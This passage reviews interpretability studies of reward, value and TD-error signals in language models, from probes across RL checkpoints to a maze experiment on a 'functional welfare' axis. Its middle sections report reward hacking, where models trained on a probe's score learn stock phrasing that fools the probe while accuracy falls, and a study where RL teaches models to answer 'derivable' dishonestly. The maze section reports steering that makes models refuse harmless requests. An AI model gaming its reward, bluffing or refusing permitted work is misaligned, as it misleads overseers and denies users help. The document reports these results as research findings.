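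When Xu and colleagues zeroed value neurons in earlier layers, the peaks and troughs of this coordinate moved. Zeroing random coordinates had little effect. They see this as evidence of a connected reward system. But they zeroed 20 percent of the coordinates this time instead of 1 percent. If the value neurons are important for reasoning in general, losing them would disturb many later signals.

### Choosing steps by predicted progress

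The dopamine probe can improve a model's answers even if the model doesn't use the signal itself. After each paragraph, Xu and colleagues had the model generate four candidates for the next step, and a program kept the one with the highest dopamine score. This solved 72.3 percent of MATH500 problems, averaged over three models. The best baseline on average, which prompts the model for the probability that each candidate is correct, solved 67.3 percent. Choosing at random solved 66.1 percent.

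The probe's lead over each model's strongest baseline is smaller, at 0.9 and 4.0 points on the two Qwen models and 0.4 points on Llama-3.1-8B. Random choice beat greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, by 4.8 points on average, so differences of a few points can arise without any information about correctness.

The probe, trained on MATH500 with Llama-3.1-8B, transferred to GSM8K, where it raised the model's accuracy from 90.7 percent with greedy decoding to 94.4 percent. But this doesn't count toward test 5 because, as with routing and early stopping, an outside program reads the score and acts on it.

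### How sparse autoencoders find features

TD errors are hard to study in mathematics problems because researchers have to estimate them from samples. In a simple game with visible rewards, researchers can calculate the TD errors of a standard learning algorithm and look for the same pattern in the model. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues did this with Llama 3 70B in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2025). They describe the model as trained only to predict text, so any TD signal they found could not have come from reinforcement learning on its weights.

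They didn't search the raw coordinates. Llama's hidden state has 8,192 of them at each layer, and a single coordinate often takes part in representing several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate these. It converts an activation h into a longer or equally long list of feature activations, most of them zero, and then adds up a fixed vector for each active feature to rebuild h. Its training minimizes

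‖h − h̃‖² + β · (penalty on total feature activity),

where h̃ is the rebuilt activation and β sets how strongly the training favors using few features. Suppose one feature stands for the vector (1, 1) and another for (1, 0). The autoencoder can rebuild the activation (3, 1) by giving the first feature an activity of 1 and the second an activity of 2.

Demircan and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each task at each of Llama's 80 layers, then looked for features whose activity correlated with TD errors. Unlike a probe, an autoencoder is trained without labels from the researcher. Searching thousands of features in 80 layers for the highest correlation will turn up some strong matches by chance, so the comparisons with other signals and the interventions matter more than the size of any one correlation.

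### Three tasks learned from the prompt

In the Two-Step Task, Llama first chose Left or Right to reach an apple or an orange, which earned no reward, then chose again and received points. The prompt recorded every choice and reward, so Llama could learn from earlier episodes. It played 100 games of 30 episodes each, with random choices in the first seven episodes. It did better than chance and often found the best route, while the 8-billion-parameter version performed at about chance.

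Demircan and colleagues compared its choices with Q-learning, a standard form of TD learning. Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each action in each state and updates it after every step:

δ = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a), then Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α·δ.

Here s′ is the new state and α is the learning rate. Suppose α is 0.1, γ is 0.99 and every estimate starts at zero. Choosing Right at the orange earns 5 points, which raises the value of that action to 0.5. The next time the player moves from the start to the orange, the move still earns no reward, but the TD error is 0.99 × 0.5, or about 0.5, so the value of that first move also begins to rise.

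Q-learning predicted Llama's choices better than a "myopic" version that learns only from immediate rewards. The difference is statistically clear, but it raises the probability assigned to a typical choice by only 2 or 3 percent. The best-matching autoencoder feature, in layer 34, had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD error. It also jumped when the experimenters changed the rewards or the effects of the moves halfway through a game, as a TD error should.

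In the grid world task, Llama read the moves of a separate Q-learning agent crossing a 5-by-5 grid and predicted what the agent would do next. Llama predicted the same moves less accurately when the experimenters replaced the rewards with random ones, so it was using the rewards. Several of Llama's features had correlations of 0.75 or more with the agent's TD errors.

A simpler way to predict the agent's moves would be to remember which action it took in its best episode. On the small grid, this strategy made much the same predictions as Llama. On a 7-by-7 grid with random starting points, its accuracy fell to about chance, while Llama kept learning to predict the moves. That rules out the memory strategy but not planning. The prompt gives the agent's coordinates, so Llama could infer where the goal is and predict that the agent will move toward it. Values in this grid depend on the distance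 to the goal, so a feature that tracks distance would also correlate with Q-values. And because Llama was predicting another agent, a feature that matches the agent's prediction errors need not track Llama's own expected reward.

The last task had no rewards. Llama read a random walk through a graph of 15 words, arranged in three groups of five, and predicted the next word. Each word had four possible successors, so perfect knowledge of the graph would give 25 percent accuracy, and Llama reached 24.3 percent.

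TD learning can apply here if it predicts future visits instead of rewards. The successor representation M(s, s′) is the expected number of future visits to s′ starting from s, with later visits counting less. Llama's features correlated more strongly with this representation (0.62) than with the probabilities of the next step alone (0.49). They also correlated much more strongly with the representation's TD errors (0.60) than with surprise at the next word (0.18). A feature can therefore look like a TD error even when there is no reward to predict.

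### Interventions on the TD features

In the Two-Step Task, Demircan and colleagues set the TD feature in layer 34 to zero before each choice and put the rebuilt activation back into the model. Llama then earned fewer points, and its choices became less like those of Q-learning. Setting the layer-34 feature least correlated with TD errors to zero didn't make its choices less like Q-learning. When they multiplied the TD feature by −10 instead, later features matched both Q-values and TD errors less closely.

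Turning off four TD features in the grid world made Llama clearly worse at predicting the agent's moves. Turning off control features from the same layers had very little effect. In the graph task, turning off one feature in layer 64 lowered accuracy from 24.3 to 18.9 percent and distorted the groups in the next layer's representation of the graph.

These results are better evidence of a causal role than the ablation of value neurons. A model should learn less without an error signal, but there is no clear reason it should need a value estimate to do algebra. A feature with almost no correlation to TD errors may also be one that Llama hardly uses, so better controls would match the TD-error features in activity and in their effect on general text prediction.

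Demircan and colleagues only turned the feature off or reversed it. Raising and lowering it would test its role more directly. If the feature works as a TD error, raising it after a poor result should make Llama choose the same action more often next time, and lowering it after a good result should have the opposite effect.

They repeated most of the analysis on Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B. Both models matched Llama closely on the grid and the graph but were worse at the Two-Step Task, and Q-learning predicted their choices less well. But the correlations between their features and the learning signals were still similar. A model can apparently have a TD-like feature without learning the task well, so the correlations alone are weak evidence that the feature drives the choices.

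A model could also improve by attending to earlier attempts that scored well, without calculating a prediction error. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) studied Qwen3-32B on creative writing, with a score of 1 or 10 after each earlier attempt in the prompt. Many attention heads attended more to the high-scoring attempts, and others attended more to the low-scoring ones.

### Learning in the prompt and learning in the weights

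Researchers call this ability in-context reinforcement learning, which *When Do We Need LLMs?* (2026) describes as doing well on unfamiliar tasks without further training. Because the weights stay fixed, after Llama reads that Right at the orange earned 5 points, that information is stored only in the text and the activations computed from it. If a new prompt leaves out the earlier episodes, Llama has to learn the task again from the beginning.

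When reinforcement learning updates the weights, as in GRPO, the reward is usually not part of the model's input. After an update, the next prompt doesn't include the earlier scores, but the model behaves differently because its weights have changed.

If the TD features work as Demircan and colleagues propose, Llama has something close to a critic within a single prompt. It estimates value, computes prediction errors and makes better choices as a result. It would still fail test 6, because none of those errors is used to update its weights. We also cannot assume that the same features are active when a model solves a mathematics problem, where no score appears in the text until the attempt is over.

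As with other internal estimates, GRPO could still strengthen the features indirectly. This could happen in agent tasks that show the model a score or test result partway through an attempt, where learning from that feedback helps the model earn more reward.

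## Correctness signals before and after reinforcement learning

Llama 3 70B had features resembling temporal-difference (TD) errors even though its weights had not been trained with reinforcement learning, so finding such features in a tuned model doesn't show that reinforcement learning produced them. To find out what reinforcement learning adds, researchers have to probe the same model at several stages of training. A probe refitted at each checkpoint measures how well correctness can be read from the activations at that stage, even if the model now represents it differently. A frozen probe, fitted once and applied to later checkpoints, measures whether the original direction still predicts correctness.

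In both kinds of comparison, the model writes different text after reinforcement learning, so a probe may improve either because the activations carry more information about correctness or only because the new text is easier to judge.

### Before and after on an arithmetic game

The clearest rise comes from a Stanford course project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026). The project used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, and an arithmetic game called Countdown. In each problem, the model has to reach a target using each of three or four given numbers exactly once. For example, it can reach 62 from 97, 11 and 46 with 97 − 46 + 11.

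They started from a version of the model that another developer had fine-tuned on worked examples. They then ran 100 steps of RLOO, which has no critic and instead uses the average reward of the other attempts at the same problem as the baseline for each attempt. A program gave a reward of 1 for a correct equation, 0.1 for a readable but wrong one, and 0 for anything else. Accuracy on 50 test problems rose from 28.6 to 53.5 percent.

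The probes were logistic regressions fitted to layer-16 activations from sampled attempts at 406 new problems. They were trained to predict whether the next answer the model wrote was correct. Each train–test split kept all attempts at a problem on the same side.

| Where the probe reads | AUROC before RL | AUROC after RL |
|---|---|---|
| End of the reasoning | 0.904 | 0.980 |
| Confident words such as "Perfect" or "this works" | 0.887 | 0.852 |
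| Random positions in the reasoning | 0.562 | 0.562 |

The rise in the probe's AUROC is limited to the end of the reasoning. By then the model has often written out an equation and its result, so in most cases the probe is probably checking a solution rather than predicting one. Problem difficulty can't explain the rise, because the average AUROC among attempts at the same problem also went up, from 0.882 to 0.927.

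This signal was already present before reinforcement learning, with an AUROC of 0.904. Training also seems to have kept much of the old direction. When Yeung and Ramaswamy applied the probe fitted before reinforcement learning to the tuned model, unchanged, its AUROC was 0.953. Roughly three-fifths of the improvement therefore appears without refitting the probe.

The probe may score higher after tuning because the activations carry a clearer correctness signal or because the text is easier to judge. A Countdown solution that ends with a checked equation is easier to judge than one that trails off, and the tuned model may have written more solutions that end this way. Unlike Kirin, Yeung and Ramaswamy don't compare the probe with a classifier that reads only the text. A direct test would be to run the tuned model's solutions through the earlier checkpoint and apply the earlier probe to the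 resulting activations. If that probe also scored about 0.95, the text would account for the gain.

A partial replication with a 1.5-billion-parameter model found an AUROC of 0.974 after reinforcement learning. It includes no matching figure from before this training, so it replicates the high score but not the rise.

### When the model changes its answer

In testing, the 0.5-billion-parameter model often gave an answer and then continued to another. The larger model almost never did this. Yeung and Ramaswamy trace the behavior to a mismatch over the token that ends a response. In 490 rollouts, the first answer was right and the last was wrong. For example, given 76, 61, 49 and 62 and a target of 96, the model first wrote a correct equation and then replaced it with 76 × 61 / 49, which is about 94.6.

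A second probe, fitted at the start of each answer, shows how the signal moved.

| First answer → last answer | Rollouts | Average score at first answer | Average score at last answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 2,983 | 0.874 | 0.823 |
| Right → wrong | 490 | 0.856 | 0.154 |
| Wrong → right | 150 | 0.156 | 0.580 |
| Wrong → wrong | 1,835 | 0.084 | 0.088 |

The score follows the answer the model is about to give, in both directions, as test 3 requires. But the score was almost as high before the model dropped a right answer as when it kept one, so the probe barely predicted the change.

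Yeung and Ramaswamy take the fall from 0.856 to 0.154 as evidence that the model does not internally retain the information that its first answer was right. The probe cannot settle this, because its training labels concerned only the next answer and so did not train it to detect information about an earlier one. A direct test would be to fit a probe at the last answer to predict whether the first answer was correct.

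### Steering along the probe direction

To test whether the model uses this direction, Yeung and Ramaswamy added it to the layer-16 activation at the end of the reasoning and let the model write its answer. They repeated this with random directions of the same length. Without an added direction, the model got 57.7 percent of 97 cases right.

| Strength of steering | Probe direction | Random direction |
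|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56.7% | 63.9% |
| 1.0 | 59.8% | 57.7% |
| 2.0 | 51.5% | 54.6% |

Steering along the probe direction did no better than steering along a random one, but this is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the signal. With 97 cases, each percentage has a standard error of about five points, so the experiment could easily miss a real effect of that size. It also measured accuracy, not whether the model accepts its current equation or tries another, which is the choice that should depend on expected success. The model has usually made that choice by the end of its reasoning. A better version of test 5 would steer the model while it is still searching and count how many more equations it tries.

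The score is still useful to an outside program. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 attempts raised accuracy from 54.9 to 67.0 percent.

### Using the probe as the reward

Because the probe was so accurate, Yeung and Ramaswamy tried training on its output instead of the checker's marks. They fitted the probe to the tuned model and used the probe's estimated probability of a correct answer as the reward. One run started from the tuned model and the other from the fine-tuned model before any reinforcement learning. The table gives the average probe score, which was the reward, and the average mark from the checker, which was not used in training.

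| Step | Tuned model: probe | Tuned model: checker | Fine-tuned model: probe | Fine-tuned model: checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.452 | 0.572 | 0.471 | 0.298 |
| 20 | 0.561 | 0.582 | 0.863 | 0.190 |
| 40 | 0.687 | 0.528 | 0.957 | 0.215 |
| 60 | 0.947 | 0.385 | 0.990 | 0.203 |
| 99 | 0.991 | 0.321 | 0.990 | 0.166 |

In the first run, the checker's average mark fell by 25 points while the probe score rose to almost 1. In the second run, accuracy on test problems fell from 29 to 7 percent. Both models had learned to write solutions that the probe scored as correct but were mostly wrong.

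In the second run, the solutions took on a fixed style. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven kinds of stock phrasing, such as "let me", "step by step", numbered steps and claims to have verified the result. At least three of these appeared in 15 percent of solutions after ordinary reinforcement learning, and in all solutions after training on the probe's score. When the task was to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68, the model produced (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which equals 84.

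A probe can go wrong like this because it learns whatever correlates with correctness in its training data. In the ordinary tuned model, the count of stock phrases had a correlation of 0.32 with correctness, so a probe that responded partly to style would have predicted better than one that ignored it. Suppose the probe gives 2 points for a valid equation and 1 point for a tidy style. On a problem the model can't solve, every attempt has an invalid equation. A checker that gives all these attempts the same mark would produce no update. The probe gives the tidy ones an extra point, so they get a positive advantage and training makes them more likely.

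The same thing happens on every problem the model finds too hard, and these updates add up because the style is the same each time. Finding a valid equation takes different steps on each problem, so it is much harder to learn. Once every solution has the style, the style no longer distinguishes right solutions from wrong ones, and its correlation with correctness fell to 0.03 in the second run. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

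Optimization can also change what a readout means in a second way. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) splits the gradient of a probe-based objective into two parts. One changes which rollouts the model writes, and the other changes the activations a given rollout produces. Yeung and Ramaswamy removed the second part by scoring each rollout with a frozen copy of the model. But they replaced that copy with the latest checkpoint every round, so the same text could still produce different activations, and a different score, later in training.

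If the failure came from rewarding wrong answers for their style, limiting that reward should prevent it. In another run, Yeung and Ramaswamy multiplied the probe's score by the checker's mark, so no wrong answer could receive more than 0.1. Accuracy did not collapse. First-answer accuracy was 61.1 percent, compared with 58.3 percent after training on the checker alone, but the gain was not statistically significant when they counted one rollout per problem. Using a probe as a baseline is, in principle, even safer, because a valid baseline changes the noise in the updates but not the goal.

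### A possible causal effect after optimization

Yeung and Ramaswamy then repeated the steering experiment on the model from the first run. At a strength of 1.0, accuracy was 25.3 percent with the probe direction and 17.0 percent with a random one. They conclude that training had turned a direction with no causal role into one that partly controls accuracy. As a control, they steered along another direction that predicts correctness but had not been part of the reward, and accuracy was slightly lower than with a random direction.

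The evidence for this effect is weak. Without steering, the model got 23.7 percent right, so steering along the probe direction added only 1.6 points. The rest of the 8.3-point gap between the probe and random directions came from the random direction lowering accuracy. That gap is only slightly larger than the differences of up to 7.2 points on the original model, which Yeung and Ramaswamy treat as noise. The experiment also used only about 100 cases, and at twice the strength, the probe direction did 5.2 points worse than the random one.

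Optimizing a direction plausibly gives it a larger role in the network. But a small rise in accuracy would not show that the model uses the direction as an estimate of expected reward, so it wouldn't pass test 5.

### Thirteen checkpoints of OLMo-2

*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) found no such sharpening in a different model, OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, an open model with one billion parameters. The study used 13 public checkpoints from the model's reinforcement learning, from step 200 to step 2,600, and grade-school math problems from GSM8K.

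First-try accuracy rose from 58.0 to 61.3 percent. With 256 attempts at each of 128 problems, the model solved 94.5 percent at least once at the first checkpoint and 96.9 percent at the last, a difference of three problems. They infer that the model already had the knowledge and that training made it more likely to use it on the first try. However, the first checkpoint had already had 200 steps of training. Also, with 256 attempts at a problem with a short numerical answer, some correct answers may come from faulty reasoning.

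To study how the model represents mistakes, Bangera and Gupta took its correct solutions and planted an error in an early step. They added 3 to a number, swapped an operator or changed the scale of a result, then had the model complete the solution. They tested whether a probe could distinguish the altered solutions from the originals, using the activation at a number in a later step that depended on the altered step. They chose this position and layer 11 of 16 in advance.

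For the first kind of error, the probe's AUROC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 at all 13 checkpoints. That spread of 0.042 is slightly smaller than the margin of error on a single reading, about 0.044. The other two kinds of error had spreads of 0.032 and 0.033. At the input layer the AUROC was 0.498, about chance level, so the probe could not detect the error from the number alone. The AUROC peaked at 0.833 in the middle layers. The length of the activation vector, which could have explained the result, had almost no predictive value (0.50 to 0.52).

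Bangera and Gupta report no detectable drift for any of the three kinds of error, but the result for changes of scale is less clear. They give an R² of 0.345 for it, apparently from fitting a straight line across the checkpoints. By an ordinary test on 13 points, a trend that strong would occur by chance only about 4 percent of the time. Still, one such result in three tests isn't very surprising, and the change was at most 0.033.

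They also checked five of the checkpoints at every layer and at six positions, using more examples, which raised the scores by about 0.1. Again they found almost no change across checkpoints. But at layer 6 the average AUROC was already 0.983, and at the altered step it was 1.000 because the altered number was in the text. These scores could hardly rise further, so the flat result at layer 11 is more informative.

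### The positive control

A flat line could mean the method is too weak to detect anything. To rule this out, Bangera and Gupta trained the same kind of probe to tell early checkpoints from late ones, using unaltered solutions. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.93 at the final answer token but was close to chance at the reasoning steps. They conclude that reinforcement learning changed how the model produces its output but not how it represents reasoning errors.

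The control shows that their method can detect a change in the activations, but not that the method would detect a better representation of errors. The activations changed most at the answer token, yet the error probe's AUROC stayed flat there too, at about 0.96. A stricter control would apply the error probe to a model trained to spot arithmetic mistakes and check that the probe's AUROC went up.

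### Why the two results differ

| | Yeung and Ramaswamy | Bangera and Gupta |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Countdown | GSM8K |
| First reading | Before RL | After 200 steps of RL |
| First-try accuracy | 28.6% → 53.5% | 58.0% → 61.3% |
| What the probe predicts | Whether the model's next answer is correct | Whether an earlier step contains a planted error |
| Main position | End of the reasoning | A later step that depends on the error |
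| AUROC | 0.904 → 0.980 | 0.798 to 0.840 throughout |

The training gain could account for the difference by itself. Accuracy rose by 25 points in one study and by 3 in the other. If the probe's AUROC rose in proportion to accuracy, the Countdown result would predict an increase of only 0.01 in OLMo-2, well within the margin of error. Any early change would also be missing from the OLMo-2 data, since the Countdown model had finished its training in half as many steps as OLMo-2 had taken before the first reading. (The steps may not be the same size.)

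On Countdown, the signal sharpened at the end of the reasoning and not at random positions, which fits the idea that reinforcement learning acts mainly near the output. But the error signal in OLMo-2 stayed flat even at the answer token, so the position of the probe matters less than the Countdown result suggests.

The labels differ more fundamentally. A planted error is much the same task at every checkpoint, so the OLMo-2 probes measure how well the model represents a particular kind of mistake. The Countdown probes measure how well correctness can be read from the model's own solutions, which changed during training. Training could therefore make a model's right and wrong solutions easier to tell apart without improving how it represents mistakes. Countdown solutions are also easier to verify, because the equation's result either equals the target or doesn't, whereas a GSM8K solution can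 contain correct arithmetic and still answer the wrong question.

Both results could therefore be right. To make them comparable, researchers could fit a probe to the correctness of OLMo-2's own answers before reinforcement learning and at each of the 13 checkpoints.

### Larger models and earlier stages of training

Comparisons on larger models use related labels, such as the truth of a statement, and suggest that most of the signal forms before reinforcement learning. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) measures how well probes tell true statements from false ones in OLMo-3. With a million labeled examples, probe error in the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 0.286 early in pretraining to 0.111 in the finished base model. In the 32-billion-parameter model, it fell from 0.177 to 0.072. Later training lowered the error further in both models, but it included fine-tuning on examples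 and on preference pairs before reinforcement learning, so comparing the base and final models can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, compared OLMo-2-7B across these stages. Each prompt listed pairs of items and asked for the partner of one of them, and a probe tried to identify the right partner from the model's activations. The probe's accuracy rose from 0.787 in the base model to 0.953 after fine-tuning on examples, then leveled off through preference tuning and RLVR. The model itself failed on 194 of 400 trials before fine-tuning, 58 after it, and 48 at the end of training. The task measures recall from the prompt rather than correctness in general, but it shows why a comparison should start just before reinforcement learning instead of from the base model.

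Directions found in a base model often persist through later training. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) finds nearly the same truthfulness direction in base, fine-tuned and instruction-tuned models, and probes trained on the base model also work on the others. Likewise, Kirin's ranking probes worked on Ouro checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning can still make a frozen probe less accurate. Ravulapalli and Chadha studied a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model during GRPO training on code. The accuracy of a probe fitted before training fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while a probe refitted after training reached 0.792. About half of the loss therefore came from a mismatch between the old probe and the new activations.

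Refitting a probe can hide a change of this kind. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, trained Qwen3-0.6B with GRPO and probed it for whether a prompt called for reasoning or factual recall. The AUROC stayed at 1.00, but the average cosine between the old and new probe directions was 0.445, an angle of about 64 degrees. This angle may overstate how much the model changed, because many different directions can separate two groups that are perfectly separable in 1,024 dimensions.

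### Truth signals in a model that learned to bluff

One test of a frozen probe uses models that reinforcement learning made worse. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) gave a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model logic puzzles that asked whether a goal follows from a set of facts and rules. The answer "derivable" earned partial reward even without a proof, while "underivable" earned a reward only if the model also listed everything that does follow, with no mistakes. When the honest answer earned too little reward on average, the model learned to call nearly every goal derivable.

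A linear probe fitted before this training still separated the two kinds of puzzle in all ten models that collapsed in this way, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. But its scores for underivable puzzles had shifted toward "derivable", so at its original cutoff it classified 55 to 98 percent of them as derivable, in line with the models' answers. The original cutoff still worked in runs where the model stayed honest or became honest again.

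The models therefore still distinguished true from false, even though their answers no longer reflected it. The result shows that a probe can keep ranking cases correctly after reinforcement learning while the level of its scores becomes misleading. It doesn't show that a model tracks its own chance of success, because the label here is a fact about the puzzle.

### One probe on two policies

The level of the scores matters for test 2, because a prediction that tracks the current policy's chances of success should rise when the policy improves. The first row of the probe-as-reward table allows a rough check, since both runs began with the same probe. The checker's average mark was 0.298 for the model before reinforcement learning and 0.572 for the tuned model. The probe's average score was slightly lower for the tuned model, at 0.452 compared with 0.471.

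The model's success rate had almost doubled, but the probe's average score had not risen. These averages come from the first step of each run, but chance is unlikely to have hidden an increase that large. The probe ranks attempts by a single model well, but its score is not a reliable estimate of expected reward across policies. Refitting the probe would correct the level of its scores, but that correction would come from the researcher's new labels.

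Lugoloobi and Russell's results bear on test 2 less directly. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a variant of GRPO, which raised its accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 64.7 to a peak of 76.2 percent, and refitted difficulty probes at every step. Probes for human difficulty ratings held steady or improved, while those for difficulty measured by other language models' results got worse in the early and middle layers, by up to half. They suggest that reinforcement learning strengthens the human notion of difficulty and overwrites the model-based one as noise.

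However, the human ratings and the ratings based on other models' results both stayed fixed while the model improved. Problems that other models fail may no longer be hard for this one, so a signal that tracked its own chances of success could move away from the ratings based on other models. The probe would then predict those ratings less well even as the signal became more accurate. Testing whether reinforcement learning strengthens the model's prediction of its own success would have required measuring its success rate on each problem again at every checkpoint and using those rates as the labels.

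## A maze experiment on what reward does to activations

It is hard to study what reward does to a language model using mathematics, because the model has already learned associations with right and wrong answers from text before reinforcement learning begins. A change in its activations during reinforcement learning may come from those associations. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) tried to avoid this problem in *How's it going?* by rewarding models for reaching one neutral emoji in a maze and punishing them for reaching another. They then compared the activations that came before each outcome.

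### The maze and its two vectors

Every tile in the maze holds one of three emoji, which Han and colleagues call Gold, Mold and Path. In one version, Gold is a triangular ruler, Mold a rolodex and Path a receipt. Gold earns 20 points, Mold loses 10, and each step on Path loses 0.1, according to *functional-wellbeing* (Africa), a replication that reuses the original maze and training code. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026), a philosopher's review of this experiment and two related ones, compares the maze to a text-based video game. The model isn't shown a picture of the maze, and on each turn it picks one of four directions. The main model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and the training used Dr. GRPO, which has no critic.

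After training, Han and colleagues averaged the activations at choices that led to each kind of tile. They then subtracted the mean of the other two averages from the Gold average, and did the same for Mold:

v_Gold = a_Gold − (a_Mold + a_Path)/2, v_Mold = a_Mold − (a_Gold + a_Path)/2.

The two vectors point in nearly opposite directions. Their cosine is about −0.85, where −1 means exactly opposite and 0 means at right angles.

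Some of this opposition comes from the arithmetic. With only Gold and Mold, the vectors would be exact opposites whatever the activations were, since a − b is the negative of b − a. Including Path prevents that, but the cosine would still be −0.5 if the three averages were equally far apart. The published figure is well below −0.5. Han and colleagues also tried subtracting only the Path average from each of the other two. Equally distant averages would then give a cosine of +0.5, but the vectors still pointed in opposing directions.

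Africa's replication shows the opposition developing during training. In Qwen3-14B, the cosine was +0.15 after 100 steps and −0.86 after 375. In Llama-3.1-8B, which failed to master the maze, it was +0.09 after 400 steps. Africa suggests that the axis appears in models that master the task, though with three models, and both successes from the Qwen family, this is still a guess. The smaller success, Qwen3-4B, reached only −0.54, hardly more than three equally distant averages would give. (These figures are averages over the later layers. In the early layers, the cosine is strongly negative in every model because Gold and Mold are different emoji.)

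Han and colleagues interpreted the vectors by checking which words each one makes more likely when passed through the model's output layer. The Mold vector made words for failure and impossibility more likely. It also pointed in a similar direction to the model's representations of negative emotions, while the Gold vector pointed in a similar direction to those of positive emotions. Vectors computed in the same way before the maze training showed little of this pattern.

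### Effects outside the maze

Han and colleagues next added the vectors to models' activations on tasks unrelated to mazes. With the Mold vector, models described themselves more negatively, expressed less confidence, refused more harmless requests and backtracked to a degree the researchers call pathological. The Gold vector had the opposite effects. It raised confidence whether or not the answer was right, so it didn't simply make the models better at judging their own accuracy.

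The axis between the two vectors also tracks correctness. On mathematics questions and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, activations lay further toward Gold and away from Mold when the answer was correct than when it was wrong. This held even among answers given with similar confidence, so the axis carries some information about correctness that the model's confidence doesn't.

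Questions can differ in difficulty even when the model is equally confident on them, though. A model may be 80 percent confident on both an easy question and a trick question that it usually gets wrong. An axis that detected trick questions would pass this check even if it carried no information about the particular answer. Comparing several answers to the same question, as Bulut did for other probes, would rule that out. The check also compares right answers with wrong ones, so it concerns verification more than forecasting.

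As a control, Han and colleagues swapped which emoji earned the reward. The effects remained, so they can't come from an unnoticed association with rulers or rolodexes. The effects also held across model sizes, model families and reinforcement-learning algorithms, and whether training updated all the weights or only a small set of added ones.

The most informative control used models that had never played the maze. The vectors from a maze-trained model steered these models in the same ways and tracked whether their answers were correct, but the axis didn't separate their moves toward Gold from their moves toward Mold. So the axis already had its meaning before the maze training, which connected the maze's outcomes to it. Han and colleagues found the effects even in models trained only on text prediction, and they describe post-training as recruiting the axis rather than creating it.

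### Supervised fine-tuning in place of reward

The effects largely persisted when Han and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example moves. Supervised fine-tuning has no reward and no penalty for stepping onto Mold, so this result makes it harder to attribute the recruiting to reward.

The two methods are more similar than they sound. With rewards of 1 and 0, the plain policy gradient amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the model's own successful attempts, because failed attempts contribute nothing. Examples of good moves also contain much of the information the rewards would have supplied, since they lead toward one tile and away from another. Still, a numerical reward doesn't seem necessary. The evidence fits the broader claim that models use this axis when they learn to seek one outcome and avoid another, however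 they are taught. Han and colleagues nevertheless kept reinforcement learning in the title of their conference version, *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*.

"Largely" allows that reward may add something, and fine-tuning a model on random walks through the maze could help to identify what, as a further control. This would teach the model how the game looks without teaching it to prefer any tile. If the vectors were still opposed and still carried emotional meaning, even the broader claim would be wrong.

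Related experiments also indicate that the representation exists before training and that training changes how the model uses it. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up to the maze experiment by Abdullah and colleagues. Before any reinforcement learning, the axis occupied a small but reliable share of the part of the activations that the model can put into words, and training enlarged that share.

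*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) added positive or negative valence directly to models' hidden states, and larger doses shifted the models' choices more. According to Jhaveri and colleagues, this effect was nearly absent in the base version of OLMo-2-32B and emerged during direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model to favor the better of two given responses and doesn't require it to sample attempts and receive rewards for them.

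### The term "functional welfare"

Han and colleagues call the direction a functional welfare axis. They use "welfare" to mean how well or badly things are going for a system relative to its goals, and "functional" to mean that they are describing welfare by its role in behavior. They don't claim that the model experiences anything.

Jhaveri and colleagues contrast this definition of functional welfare with a broader one from Ren and colleagues, who count any behavior that would be a sign of good or bad welfare in a being with moral status. On the narrower definition, a model that is failing at its task has low functional welfare even if its behavior remains cheerful. Jhaveri and colleagues combine the two, counting welfare-like behavior only if it varies with the model's representation of how well it is doing.

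Williams argues that none of this evidence yet distinguishes a pleasant or unpleasant state, even a purely functional one, from similar alternatives. A model could produce similar results by having a preference, judging something to be good, attributing a feeling to someone or playing a role. There are fewer explanations to choose between on the question of whether the model contains a critic.

### Expected reward, goal progress or general positivity

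The axis might represent the reward the model expects, its progress toward a goal, or whether things are good or bad. Only the first would make it an estimate of value. But the effects appear in models that have never received a reward, so the axis can't have begun as an estimate of training reward, although it might become one later.

An estimate of reward should also vary with the size of the reward. A route earns 19.5 points if it has five Path steps before Gold, 15 if it has fifty, and −10.5 if it has five before Mold. In a public exchange about the paper, a reader asked whether the vectors track a route's overall reward or only the tile it ends on. Han didn't know, but expected the vectors to separate high-reward routes from low-reward ones and planned to check.

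If that check mixed routes ending in Gold with routes ending in Mold, the last tile alone would produce a strong correlation with total reward. Even among routes ending in Gold, total reward includes the penalties for steps already taken, whereas value depends only on the reward still to come, so the value one move away from Gold is about the same after five steps as after fifty. A cleaner design would add another good tile worth 5 points and compare the activations one move away from Gold with those one move away from the new tile.

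Han and colleagues favor interpreting the axis between Mold and Gold as goal progress, which explains why correct answers and moves toward Gold fall on the same side. What goals a model trained only to predict text could have is less clear. It may instead be representing how things are going for a character in the text. Williams describes a finding of this kind by Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, who computed vectors for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main axis of variation among these vectors correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of how positive each emotion is, but the model used the same representations for its own persona, the user and fictional characters. Suppose a model loses a game of chess to a delighted user. Its activations should move toward Mold if the axis between Mold and Gold tracks the model's own goals, and toward Gold if it tracks the mood of the conversation.

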